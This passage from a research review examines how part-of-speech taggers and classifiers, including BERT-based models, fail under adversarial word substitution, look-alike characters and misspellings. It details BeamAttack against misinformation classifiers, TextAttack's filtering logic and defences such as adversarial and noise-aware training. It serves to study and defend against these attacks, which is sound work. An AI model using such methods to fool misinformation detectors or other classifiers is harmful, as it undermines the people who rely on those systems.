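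Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, also measured the splitting directly. At the highest typo rate, BERT's input grew by almost 30%, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%. But PIXEL was less accurate on clean English and much harder to train. On one task it learned nothing useful at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried, whereas BERT succeeded every time.

Character models have a similar drawback. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) found that they did very well on the details of Turkish word endings but did worse than a word-piece model at part-of-speech tagging. A developer who expects mostly clean text would therefore give up some accuracy on that text in exchange for robustness.

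Ordinary misspellings harm current models less than these benchmarks might suggest. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) inserted real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history into test data in six languages for three tasks, including named entity recognition. Averaged over all tasks and languages, the nine models lost only 2.3 to 4.3 points. Prompted models also handle old-fashioned spelling well. The best one in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tagged about 97% of tokens correctly in Late Modern English letters. Common misspellings and older spellings appear in the models' training text. Words with a colon between the letters or a Cyrillic character in the middle are much rarer there, which may be why such edits do more harm.

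## Tagging errors in text not written to fool a tagger

Taggers make mistakes in ordinary text and in text that someone altered to mislead a different program, such as a fake-news detector. Nobody chose the words in either kind of text by watching the tagger's output, so these errors represent everyday failures better than errors from a controlled attack do.

### Tag changes after attacks on other systems

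BeamAttack changes words in a text until a classifier mislabels it. It hides a word, uses RoBERTa to generate replacements that fit the gap, and keeps the versions that most change the classifier's output. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) covers five tasks, including detecting propaganda in news articles and rumours on Twitter. The attack produced 6,503 successful examples.

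The team then ran Flair's English tagger on the texts before and after the attack. In 2,130 cases, the attack replaced a single word and the number of tags stayed the same.

| Tags that changed | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 933 | 43.8% |
| One | 851 | 39.95% |
| Two or more | 346 | 16.2% |

These are not error rates, because nobody tagged either version by hand. A changed tag can mean several things:

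- The word class really changed. In one example, *Rage Against the Machine stopped being together* became *Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants*. *Together* is an adverb and *pants* is a noun, so the tag should change.
- The tagger was right before the edit and wrong after it.
- The tagger was wrong before the edit and right after it.
- The tagger divided the new text into tokens differently, which moved the later tags out of line.

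The last problem affected a tweet in which the attack replaced the hashtag *#ParisAttacks* with *#terrorism*. Flair split the new hashtag into three tokens and tagged each as a noun, and the comparison counted eight changed tags.

An unchanged tag can also be wrong. The same tweet contains the phrase *demanding freedom of #CharlieHebdo suspects*, where *suspects* is a noun. Both printed lists of tags have a verb between *of* and the hashtag that the attack replaced, although that part of the tweet has no verb. Flair almost certainly mistook *suspects* for a verb both times, so the comparison showed no change.

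The choice of tags also affects the counts. Flair uses Penn Treebank tags, which BeamAttack converted to the 17 universal tags, so changes of tense are not counted. The conversion also turns every verb tag except the one for modals into VERB, so replacing the auxiliary *was* with the main verb *left* would not count as a change, though it would under the Universal Dependencies annotation rules. The most common single changes were between nouns and proper nouns, which may differ only by a capital letter, and between symbols and punctuation.

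The 346 texts with two or more tag changes are the most relevant to indirect errors. Unless the tokens moved, at least one of these changes must be on a word that the attack did not alter. But the correct tag of that word may also have changed.

Tags changed least often in the propaganda texts, where 58% of the substitutions left every tag the same. Substitutions in the Twitter threads more often changed several tags. The team attributes this to informal writing, links and user names. Length may also contribute, since the threads average 146 words and the propaganda texts 22, so the threads have more tags that could change.

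Some of the altered texts may have no correct tags. People who reviewed a sample of BeamAttack's output from the fact-checking task judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Texts with a changed meaning can still be used to test a tagger, but annotators may disagree on how to tag nonsense. The sample was not restricted to single-word edits, so nonsense may be rarer among the 2,130.

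### Taggers as filters in attack tools

BeamAttack accepts substitutes of any word class, though its developers suggest that a restriction might make the output more fluent. Many other attacks use a tagger to reject substitutes of a different class. TextAttack, a software toolkit for attacks on language systems, has a filter of this kind, adapted from a synonym attack called TextFooler. Its code does the following:

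1. Take the original word with up to four words before it and three after it.
2. Tag this short stretch and note the word's tag.
3. Put the substitute in the same place and tag the stretch again.
4. Accept the substitute if the two tags match. By default, also accept it if one is a noun and the other a verb.

The default tagger comes from NLTK, an older language toolkit, and uses coarse tags that do not record tense or number. Users can choose Flair or Stanza instead.

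The table shows what can happen with *The clerk will record the heavy loss*. The filter's tags are invented, but the decisions follow from the code.

| Substitution | Correct tags | Filter's tags | Default decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *heavy* → *severe* | adjective, adjective | adjective, adjective | accept | good substitute kept |
| *heavy* → *bank* | adjective, noun | adjective, adjective | accept | bad substitute admitted |
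| *heavy* → *light* | adjective, adjective | adjective, noun | reject | good substitute lost |
| *clerk* → *judge* | noun, noun | noun, verb | accept | good substitute kept despite a tagging error |
| *record* → *ledger* | verb, noun | verb, noun | accept | bad substitute admitted despite correct tags |

If an experimenter used this filter to attack another tagger and kept the original tags as the answer key, accepting *bank* would produce the kind of false success described earlier. Rejecting *light* causes the opposite problem, because it removes a valid test of a word that is hard to tag. The *ledger* case would also make the answer key wrong, so anyone using TextAttack against a tagger should turn off the exception for nouns and verbs.

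The short window can also cause errors. In *The clerks who work in the old tax office record every loss*, the filter would tag *record* using only *the old tax office record every loss*. Without the subject, *clerks*, *office record* looks like a noun phrase. A tagger that gets the whole sentence right might still fail on this fragment.

The code adds two further risks. By default, the filter takes the surrounding words from the original text, even if the attack has already replaced some of them, so it never tags the attack's final sentence. It also takes a word's tag from that word's first occurrence in the window. In *I know that that clerk left*, it would use the tag of the first *that* when checking a replacement for the second.

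Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how often substitution attacks damage grammar. They ran a grammar checker on texts before and after two attacks on classifiers. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of those from another synonym attack, GeneticAttack. Some types of error became far more frequent across the 3,115 examples:

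| Error | Example after the attack | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after *to* | *want to knew* | 2 | 123 |
| *A* before a plural | *a grates, lanky flick* | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after a word such as *can't* | *can't compares* | 25 | 328 |
| Wrong verb form after *they* | *they does* | 7 | 78 |

A better tagger would not have prevented most of these. *Know* and *knew* are both verbs under coarse tags, as are *do* and *does*, so the filter would pass them even if it tagged every word correctly. A filter that used Penn tags could reject them.

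The second example probably does involve a tagging error. The original phrase was *a grating, emaciated flick*, where *grating* is an adjective. *Grates* can be a noun or a verb but not an adjective. If the filter worked as intended, its tagger must have tagged *grating* as a noun or verb, or *grates* as an adjective.

Morris and colleagues then added the grammar checker to TextFooler and required substitutes to be much closer in meaning. TextFooler's success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. The grammar checker accounted for little of the fall, since removing it while keeping the other restrictions raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. Apparently, the similarity requirement had already excluded most of the ungrammatical substitutes that fooled the classifiers. An attack on a tagger doesn't need that requirement, so a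 grammar checker would probably exclude more substitutes there.

### Nouns and verbs in ordinary sentences

Many of these filter errors involve words that can be either a noun or a verb. Taggers also make errors on such words in sentences that nobody has edited. In *The pond attracts mites, flies and beetles*, for example, *flies* is a noun, but a tagger may label it a verb.

*A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (Elkahky, Webster and colleagues, 2018) tests this weakness with more than 30,000 naturally occurring examples in which the choice between noun and verb is not trivial. Taggers that scored above 97% on the *Wall Street Journal* test, and within a point of one another, got between 57% and 75% of these examples right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

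The standard test can hide such large differences. Suppose hard noun-verb cases make up one token in 50. A tagger that gets 75% of them right loses 0.5 percentage points of overall accuracy to these cases, and one that gets 57% right loses 0.86 points. An 18-point gap on the challenge set then becomes a gap of about a third of a point on ordinary text.

The team raised the strongest tagger's accuracy from 75% to 89% by giving it contextual word embeddings, which represent the same word by different vectors in different sentences, and adding training examples aimed at the ambiguity. With the better tags, a speech synthesiser made 28% fewer errors than the best earlier trained model when choosing between pronunciations of words such as *record*.

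Transformer encoders, which are now standard, have contextual vectors built in, so a current tagger would probably score higher than 57% to 75%. But even the improved tagger got about one example in nine wrong on sentences that a person can read easily.

### Arabic, medieval Romance and formal Greek

English newspaper text is the easiest for most taggers because so much of it is available for training. Studies from 2026 are broader and include prompted language models.

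Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) tested four models on Arabic news in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*. Arabic attaches many conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns to the neighbouring word, so one written word can correspond to several in English. The researchers told each model that it was an expert in the Penn Arabic Treebank, gave it a fixed list of tokens, and asked for 14 grammatical features of each token in a structured format. The prompt also listed the permitted values of every feature.

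In a second version, the prompt included ten annotated sentences from the treebank's training portion, chosen because they resembled the test sentence in spelling and wording. The table gives accuracy on the part of speech alone.

| Tagger | No examples, % | Ten examples, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 96.9 |
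| CAMeL Tools (trained on the treebank) | 98.8 | – |

With examples, Gemini comes within two points of the specialised tagger but still makes about 2.6 times as many errors. The gap is wider when all 14 features must be right, with Gemini correct on 86.6% of tokens and the specialised tagger on 96.3%. Gemini took almost 27 hours and cost $108 to tag the test set of about 63,000 words with examples, while CAMeL Tools took just over a minute.

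The ten examples also make the comparison less favourable to prompting than it appears. Adel and colleagues drew them from 15,000 annotated sentences, and the full test used about half of that collection. Someone with that much annotated text could train a specialised tagger instead.

Medieval texts are difficult for a different reason, which is that spelling was not fixed. Occitan scribes, for example, wrote the word for "fire" as both *fuoc* and *foc*. This variation resembles deliberate character noise, but it follows the habits of writers and regions.

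In *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*, Schöffel and Garces Arias (2026) compared two existing taggers with two open language models on a 14th-century Occitan saint's life, a 13th-century Catalan chronicle and a 15th-century French medical treatise. Their basic prompt told the model it was an expert in medieval Romance languages, listed the 17 universal tags and asked for each word with its tag. A longer version added notes on spelling and nine tagged words from the three languages, without the sentences they came from.

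| Tagger | Occitan, % | Catalan, % | French, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLaF | 65.7 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| UDPipe | 68.0 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, basic prompt | 62.5 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompt with examples | 69.4 | 79.5 | 84.8 |
| Phi-4 14B, basic prompt | 72.8 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| Phi-4 14B, prompt with examples | 75.0 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on the same language | 80.1 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
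| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on the best pair of languages | 89.3 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on all three | 89.7 | 89.2 | 88.2 |

Schöffel and Garces Arias's French results do not support their conclusion that language models consistently outperform the older taggers. UDPipe beat every prompted model on the French text, and the only model that beat UDPipe was fine-tuned on French and Catalan together. The French text has just 2,443 tokens, and a fifth of them formed the test set for the fine-tuned models. A score of 93.1% on about 490 tokens has a margin of error of roughly two points.

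On the Occitan texts, the prompted Phi-4 model had F1 scores of about 84 for nouns and 80 for verbs, but only 45 for auxiliaries, 53 for pronouns and 54 for adverbs. These scores would help an attacker more than the overall accuracy would, because they show which kinds of words to try first. Schöffel and Garces Arias did not test a fine-tuned transformer encoder, so their results do not show whether tagging such texts requires a 12-billion-parameter model.

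Katharevousa is a formal variety of Greek that the Greek state used until the language reform of 1976. It mixes modern official vocabulary with older grammar. Mikros and Fitsilis (2026), in *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text*, tested taggers on written questions from the Greek parliament of 1976 and 1977:

| Tagger | % of tokens correct |
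|---|---|
| Stanza, trained on Ancient Greek | 52.9 |
| Stanza, trained on Modern Greek | 61.3 |
| spaCy, trained on Modern Greek | 67.2 |
| Stanza, retrained on Katharevousa | 76.9 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned on Katharevousa | 82.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Katharevousa | 88.9 |
| Feature-based model, trained on Katharevousa | 90.4 |

The simplest of the retrained models did best, with only 1,357 training sentences. Its hand-written features record the word and its surroundings directly, which may help when there is too little text to fine-tune a large encoder well.

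Part of the difficulty comes from scanning, because the software that read the page images got 1.27% of characters wrong. If these mistakes were independent, about 6% of five-letter words would contain one (1 − 0.9873⁵ ≈ 0.06). This is much less noise than the character benchmarks add, but it occurred naturally.

The Greek scores also depend on reference tags that a large language model produced. A program checked the tags' format and structure, but experts had not fully reviewed them. The models trained on Katharevousa learned from tags made in the same way as the test tags, so they could gain accuracy by copying the language model's tagging patterns, including its mistakes. The 23-point gap between spaCy and the best retrained model reflects both this advantage and a real improvement on unfamiliar Greek.

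Medical researchers are also interested in tagging other languages, because they count nouns, verbs and pronouns in patients' speech. Redenlab's *Automated parts–of–speech tagging in 52 language varieties* (2026) benchmarks taggers for this purpose. A tagger that confuses nouns with verbs changes these counts.

### Errors and differences of convention

A prompted model may not have learned the rules that a treebank's annotators followed, so some of its "errors" may be reasonable under other rules. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) makes a strong version of this claim. In experiments from spring 2025, GPT-4o-mini tagged 91.1% of 202 tokens correctly when the prompt asked only for tags. Coppola judged many of the tags counted as mistakes to be arguably correct, and concluded that with good instructions language models are "effectively flawless" at tagging.

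The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The test used 25 sentences from Universal Dependencies, and 91.1% accuracy on 202 tokens means 18 errors. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. The true accuracy on these tokens would be 99% only if at least 16 of the 18 errors were differences of convention, and Coppola does not report how many were.

Manning found that slightly more than half of the Stanford tagger's errors were questionable. If the same share applied here, about 10 of the 18 errors would be questionable and 8 would be real, for an accuracy of about 96%. The true share could be higher or lower, because the two taggers make different kinds of mistakes.

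Coppola also reports a score of 89.6% on 436 tokens when the model had to parse the sentences as well. One table lists the model as GPT-4o-mini and another as GPT-4o. The Stanford parser scored 97.8% in that comparison. It had the advantage of learning from annotated text, so its lead could reflect better command of grammar, better knowledge of the annotation conventions, or both.

Adel and colleagues give more specific evidence of differences in convention. The Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in meaning. Their answer key records the form, but Gemini often gave the meaning. Most of the gap between Gemini and CAMeL Tools on grammatical case came from words whose case the treebank marks as undefined. Gemini got 72.6% of these right and CAMeL Tools 94.4%, while the two were almost equal on the remaining words. These examples concern gender, number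 and case, so they do not show how many part-of-speech errors have the same explanation.

The benefit of annotated examples suggests the same conclusion. Ten examples reduced Gemini's part-of-speech errors on the Arabic test from 7.5% of tokens to 3.1%. Examples can teach a model the treebank's conventions and also help it with grammar it had misunderstood, so the reduction does not measure either effect alone.

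Such disagreements would distort the results of an attack on a prompted model. When two tags are defensible for a word, a small edit elsewhere might move the model from the treebank's choice to the other. A scoring program would count this as a successful attack, though a competent annotator might accept both tags.

### From common errors to the worst case

Observed errors give an attacker places to start, such as auxiliaries, unusual spellings and words that can be nouns or verbs, but they do not show how often a deliberate search would succeed. The improved tagger got 89% of the examples in the noun-verb challenge set right. Suppose an attacker could put any of ten ambiguous words into a sentence without changing the other words' tags, and each had an independent 11% chance of causing an error. At least one would then succeed 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). With the earlier accuracy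 of 75%, the figure would be 94%.

The attempts would not be independent, because all ten words would share the same context. A good tagger might recognise all ten as nouns in a clear sentence such as *The _____ was late*, but mistag several in a less clear one. The average error rate is the same whether or not errors cluster in this way, so it cannot show how many sentences contain a weak point.

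A low score on unfamiliar text also does not measure how vulnerable a tagger is to edits. The spaCy tagger got almost a third of the Katharevousa tokens wrong in unedited text, and many of those wrong tags might stay the same after a substitution.

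## Tests of defences that retrain or correct

Developers can try to protect a tagger by changing its training, correcting the text before tagging, or combining several models. The best measure of any such defence is how many errors an attacker can still cause. Most experiments on taggers instead measure accuracy on ordinary text or under random noise, which is easier.

### Adversarial training on word vectors

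Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to mislead it, together with the correct labels. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, applied it to a recurrent tagger with a CRF. They altered the vectors that represent words and characters, not the text itself, so they never had to find a real word at the end of a step. Each training step works like this:

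1. Join the vectors of all the words and characters in the sentence into one long list of numbers, s, and compute the loss J(s).
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to s.
3. Take a step of length ε in that direction, η = ε · g / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Adjust the tagger to lower the combined loss, ½ J(s) + ½ J(s + η).

If g were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and a step of length 0.5 would be (0.3, 0.4). The fast gradient sign method changes every number by the same amount, whereas this version changes the most influential numbers most.

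Training could make the vectors so large that a step of fixed length hardly mattered. To prevent this, Yasunaga and colleagues rescaled every number in the vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1. They set the step's length, ε, to α√D, where D is the count of numbers in s. A rescaled list of D numbers has a length of about √D, so α is the size of the step relative to the whole input. They chose α for each treebank by accuracy on unaltered development sentences, and used 0.01 for the Penn Treebank.

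Accuracy on the Penn Treebank rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, a small but statistically significant gain. It also rose in all 27 languages of a Universal Dependencies test, by 0.20 points on average in the 21 languages with more training text and by 0.35 points in the six with less. Finnish gained most, from 94.54% to 95.40%. The table breaks down the results of one run by how often a word occurs in the training text. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tokens.

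| Test tokens | Number | Standard training, % | Adversarial training, % | Extra tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 129,654 | 97.53 | 97.57 | 52 |
| English, seen 1–10 times | 7,687 | 95.36 | 95.52 | 12 |
| English, never seen | 3,240 | 92.25 | 92.01 | −8 |
| English, next to a never-seen word | 6,480 | 97.76 | 98.06 | 19 |
| French, all | 7,210 | 96.48 | 96.63 | 11 |
| French, seen 1–10 times | 839 | 94.05 | 94.88 | 7 |
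| French, never seen | 356 | 87.64 | 87.92 | 1 |
| French, next to a never-seen word | 712 | 95.08 | 95.37 | 2 |

In English, the method tagged unseen words slightly less accurately, although the abstract reports better tagging of rare and unseen words. The gain on the neighbours of unseen words is more interesting, because an unfamiliar substitute can also cause errors in the words around it. However, that gain was only 19 tokens out of 6,480, and the unseen words occurred naturally in the newspaper text rather than as adversarial substitutes.

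Yasunaga and colleagues did not test the tagger on altered sentences, so their results are not evidence of robustness to text attacks. A simpler explanation for the gains, which they also give, is that slightly shifted vectors act as extra training examples and stop the tagger from fitting its training sentences too closely. This would also explain why languages with little training text gained most.

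A rough calculation suggests that the method may do little against word substitution. The English tagger used 100 numbers per word and 30 per character, so for a sentence of 24 five-letter words, D is 24 × 100 + 120 × 30 = 6,000 and the step is 0.01 × √6,000 ≈ 0.77 long. After rescaling, the vectors of two unrelated words are about 14 apart. Those of two words with a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, are still about 6 apart. The shifted vector of a word therefore stays well short of most other words, even if the whole step falls on that word. Training could still have some effect beyond that distance, but only a test with real substitutes would show whether it does.

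Later work on transformer encoders has the same gap. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) applied four versions of the method to PubMedBERT, a BERT model for medical text. Averaged over the four versions, F1 rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points on four named entity datasets. The largest gain was on the NCBI disease data, from 87.82 to 88.75. Skipping the adversarial step for a random half of the training batches worked just as well, with an F1 of 88.93 on the same data.

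They report a saving in computation of up to 50%, but the saving only approaches that figure as the number of gradient steps per batch grows without limit. With three steps, their own formula for computation gives 37.5%. They also conclude that the method makes models more robust, but they report scores only for unaltered text. The 50% "success rate" of attacks in their experiments is the probability that a batch receives the adversarial step. They could have tested robustness directly with the context-word attack that Dirkson and colleagues had already published, which used the same NCBI data.

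### Retraining on adversarial sentences

Han and colleagues retrained their victim tagger on the treebank plus 1,000 sentences from their generator. Accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 97.55% to 97.68% (p = 0.027), or about 5% fewer errors. They do not report attacking the retrained tagger, so this result is not evidence that retraining made it harder to attack.

Part of the gain may come from having more text. In the matching experiment on parsing, Han and colleagues added 2,000 generated sentences, and the share of words linked to the correct head rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. When they instead added 2,000 ordinary newspaper sentences on which the two reference parsers agreed, the share rose to 95.51%, a gain more than two-fifths as large. They report no such comparison for the tagger.

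Han and colleagues did test the retrained parser against adversarial sentences. Volunteers found errors in 35 of 50 sentences (70%), down from 36 (72%), and the share of wrong links fell from 18.3% to 17.0%. The paper gives the one-sentence difference a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. An ordinary one-tailed sign test gives p = 0.5 when one side leads by one sentence, however many sentences changed in each direction, so the result is compatible with no protection. Han and colleagues combined the sign test with bootstrap resampling, which draws many new samples from the same 50 sentences. Counting those samples as independent evidence would produce a p-value this small.

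Wang and colleagues retrained parsers on a much larger scale, with an adversarial version of the treebank's whole training set. The table shows their results for one type of parser with four kinds of word vectors.

| Word vectors | Attack success before, % | Attack success after, % | Correct heads on clean text before, % | Correct heads on clean text after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 55.3 | 38.5 | 95.36 | 95.32 |
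| ELMo | 47.5 | 33.2 | 96.29 | 96.17 |
| ELECTRA | 50.6 | 33.4 | 97.12 | 96.96 |
| RoBERTa | 46.1 | 29.5 | 97.09 | 97.03 |

Earlier researchers had used fewer adversarial examples, partly for fear of lowering accuracy on clean text. Here that accuracy fell by 0.16 points or less. For most of the parsers, robustness stopped improving once training included 50% to 70% of the adversarial examples.

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they searched for new substitutions against each retrained parser or reused the old sentences. This matters because their adversarial examples work less well on a copy of the same parser trained from a different random start. If they reused the old sentences, that effect alone could account for about 10 of the 17 points gained with GloVe and about 6 of the 17 with RoBERTa, which would still leave some benefit from retraining.

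### Training on misspelt text

Eger and Benz tested whether training on misspelt text protects a RoBERTa tagger against the nine edits described under "Benchmarks that misspell or disguise words". They trained one version on each edit, mixing all three perturbation levels. For each edit, they also trained a version on the other eight, to imitate a developer facing an unfamiliar attack.

Averaged over edits and levels, training on the edit used in the test raised tagging accuracy by 16 points, training on all the other edits raised it by 4, and training on a single different edit raised it by 1. The table gives the accuracy after training, with the change from the unprotected tagger in brackets.

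| Edit in the test | Level 0.2, trained on the same edit | Level 0.2, trained on the others | Level 0.8, trained on the same edit | Level 0.8, trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 92.7 (+11.3) | 87.5 (+6.1) | 81.0 (+62.8) | 19.4 (+1.3) |
| Look-alike characters | 88.0 (+7.4) | 85.2 (+4.7) | 31.4 (+8.9) | 25.0 (+2.6) |
| All letters shuffled | 88.5 (+6.4) | 84.5 (+2.4) | 62.3 (+21.8) | 45.7 (+5.3) |
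| Keyboard typos | 90.1 (+5.1) | 87.7 (+2.7) | 63.0 (+22.0) | 46.5 (+5.5) |
| Vowels removed | 93.3 (+8.1) | 86.0 (+0.8) | 86.1 (+41.4) | 48.7 (+4.0) |
| Natural typos | 88.5 (+3.2) | 88.2 (+2.8) | 66.8 (+16.7) | 56.8 (+6.7) |
| Inner letters shuffled | 92.0 (+6.0) | 88.3 (+2.3) | 86.2 (+18.3) | 73.7 (+5.7) |
| Last letter cut | 94.6 (+6.0) | 90.0 (+1.4) | 93.0 (+17.9) | 79.4 (+4.3) |
| Phonetic respelling | 94.9 (+4.3) | 89.7 (−0.9) | 94.4 (+5.4) | 87.7 (−1.2) |

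Much of the 16-point average gain comes from heavy noise. At the lowest noise level, which is closest to a small edit, the average gain is 6.4 points for a known edit and 2.5 for an unfamiliar one. The results for natural typos at that level are encouraging, because training on other edits helped almost as much as training on the typos themselves.

Inserted symbols and look-alike characters did similar damage to the unprotected tagger, but training helped far more against the symbols. The program picks a symbol from a short list and repeats it throughout a word, so a tagger can learn to ignore the symbols. Each letter has up to 20 look-alikes, so there is much more to learn.

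Eger and Benz sort the edits into three groups. The largest contains inserted symbols, look-alikes, removed vowels, cut endings and both kinds of typo, and training on one of these edits tends to protect against the others. For example, training on keyboard typos raised accuracy at level 0.5 from 48% to 58% against look-alikes and from 47% to 59% against inserted symbols.

The two kinds of shuffling form another group, but training on fully shuffled words helped against shuffled inner letters by up to 4 points, while training on shuffled inner letters helped against full shuffling by at most half a point.

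Training on any other single type of edit lowered accuracy against phonetic respelling by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The phonetic program left many words unchanged, so these losses probably reflect the drop in accuracy that the training causes on clean text.

Training a tagger to resist one kind of edit can also make it more vulnerable to another. Training on fully shuffled words lowered the tagger's accuracy under heavy symbol insertion from 18.2% to 10.5%. Training on natural typos reportedly raised it to 47.71%, but that figure looks like a copying error because it also appears in the results for heavy keyboard typos.

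On clean text, accuracy dropped from about 97% to between 95.0% and 96.1%. The versions trained on many edits averaged 95.6%, so they made roughly a third to a half more errors than the unprotected tagger. They gained an average of 2.5 points at level 0.2, so training on many edits raises overall accuracy only if at least about a third of the incoming text is misspelt at that level. The loss on clean text might be smaller if the training data also included unaltered sentences, which Eger and Benz do not list in the mixture.

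### Defences against look-alike characters

Eger and colleagues tried several defences against VIPER, their program for replacing letters with look-alikes:

- Adversarial training replaces a fifth of the characters in the training text, using the picture-based list of look-alikes.
- Visual character vectors describe each character by the 576 pixels of its image, so that similar-looking characters start out with similar vectors.
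- Rule-based recovery replaces every unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark whose image is closest.

The main tests used substitutes from the description-based list. On average, only four or five of a character's 20 substitutes appear on both lists, so most of the substitutes in the tests were new to the tagger. With half the characters replaced, adversarial training improved tagging by 12 points, measured as a share of the clean score. Visual vectors alone made it slightly worse, but combining the two improved it by about 20 points. Adversarial training may have taught the tagger to use the visual information, since clean training text contains almost no look-alikes.

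Adversarial training with random substitute characters also helped, but less than training with look-alike characters. Part of the benefit therefore comes from learning to cope with missing letters in general, rather than learning which characters look alike.

The defended models still performed much worse on perturbed text than on clean text. The unprotected taggers already scored below 60% of their clean score with 40% of characters replaced, so a gain of 20 points at 50% leaves the best-protected tagger below 80%. The chunker with the combined defence scored below 60% of the clean score when VIPER replaced 90% of characters.

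Rule-based recovery restored almost all the lost accuracy on the "easy" list of accented letters, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean text because English sentences contain some legitimate foreign characters. It did worse than the combined defence on the description-based list. For example, that list includes the Cyrillic letter *и* as a substitute for *i*, but *и* looks more like a reversed *n*, so the rule could easily restore the wrong letter. An attacker who knew the rule could choose such characters.

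### Noise-aware training

The defences so far either replace clean training text with altered text or add a fixed set of new sentences. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, train a sequence labeller on each sentence and a freshly misspelt copy at the same time. Their program inserts, deletes or substitutes characters with equal probability, at an overall noise level of 10%. They propose two losses, where x is the clean sentence and x̃ the misspelt copy:

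augmentation: J(x) + α J(x̃)

stability: J(x) + α Σ KL(P(x), P(x̃))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The sum runs over the tokens, and Namysl and colleagues set α to 1.

Suppose *record* is a verb in a sentence, and a tagger gives it a probability of 0.9 of being a verb and 0.1 of being a noun, but gives the misspelling *recrod* 0.6 and 0.4. The augmentation loss for that token is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and the stability loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. If the tagger wrongly gave both spellings a 0.8 probability of being a noun, the stability loss would be zero, while the augmentation loss would be −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The stability term penalises only differences between the two predictions, so in stability training only the clean term J(x) pushes the tagger towards the correct tag.

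Namysl and colleagues tested both losses on named entity recognition in English and German. The test text had real error patterns from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, and from two collections of human misspellings. Both losses improved accuracy on noisy text for every recogniser they tried and preserved it on clean text. Augmentation did slightly better, though they had not tuned the settings carefully. Training used only simple artificial errors, so the results also show that its benefits carry over to realistic ones.

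Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, extended the work to part-of-speech tagging and replaced the artificial errors with learned ones:

1. They turned 10 million sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions.
2. An OCR program read the images, which gave pairs of correct and faulty sentences.
3. A neural network learned from these pairs to turn correct text into faulty text.
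4. During training of the tagger, this network supplied new errors in every pass through the data.

Real OCR errors cluster, so some passages come out perfectly and others are almost unreadable. The earlier program altered each character independently, which spread its errors much more evenly. In 2020 Namysl and colleagues had found no advantage in matching the frequencies of individual character errors. The learned errors, which also reproduce the clustering, did improve results. Retraining the word vectors on OCR output helped too, including with human typing errors.

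The method copies each original tag to the corresponding faulty word, so, as with truncation, it is unclear whether the copied tags are still the true ones. In the paper's example, *a nice search engine* becomes *a mice search engine*, and *mice* keeps the adjective tag. A person who recognises the mistake would probably agree with that tag, but one who tags the sentence as written would call *mice* a noun. The example also loses its full stop, so the tagger has no token to label there.

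### Correcting the text first

Another option is to correct misspelt words before the model reads them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recogniser in front of text classifiers, which small misspellings could otherwise reduce to random guessing. The recogniser is a recurrent network that reads words in a "semi-character" form, which ignores the order of the letters between the first and last, so *recrod* and *record* are identical inputs.

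The most accurate recogniser was not always the most robust, and Pruthi and colleagues stress the need to limit a recogniser's sensitivity, which is how readily different misspellings produce different outputs. Suppose, for example, that one recogniser repairs 196 of the 200 one-letter misspellings of an eight-letter word and turns the other four into four different words. A second repairs only 180 but replaces the other 20 with the same neutral marker. The first is more accurate, but it gives an attacker four wrong inputs to try on the model instead of one.

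Spelling correction has other limits. A corrector that looks only for unknown words would miss *mice* in place of *nice*, and it offers no protection against swapping one correctly spelled word for another, such as *judge* for *clerk*. Namysl and colleagues also point out that a corrector passes on a single best guess without information about how the next program will use it. In their 2021 experiments, training on learned errors worked better than correcting the text first.

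### Averaging several models

Because adversarial examples often exploit one model's weaknesses, Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities from several parsers. Taggers that choose each tag separately could easily be averaged in the same way. If three taggers put the probability that *record* is a verb at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 after an edit, the average is 0.6, so the word is still correctly tagged as a verb.

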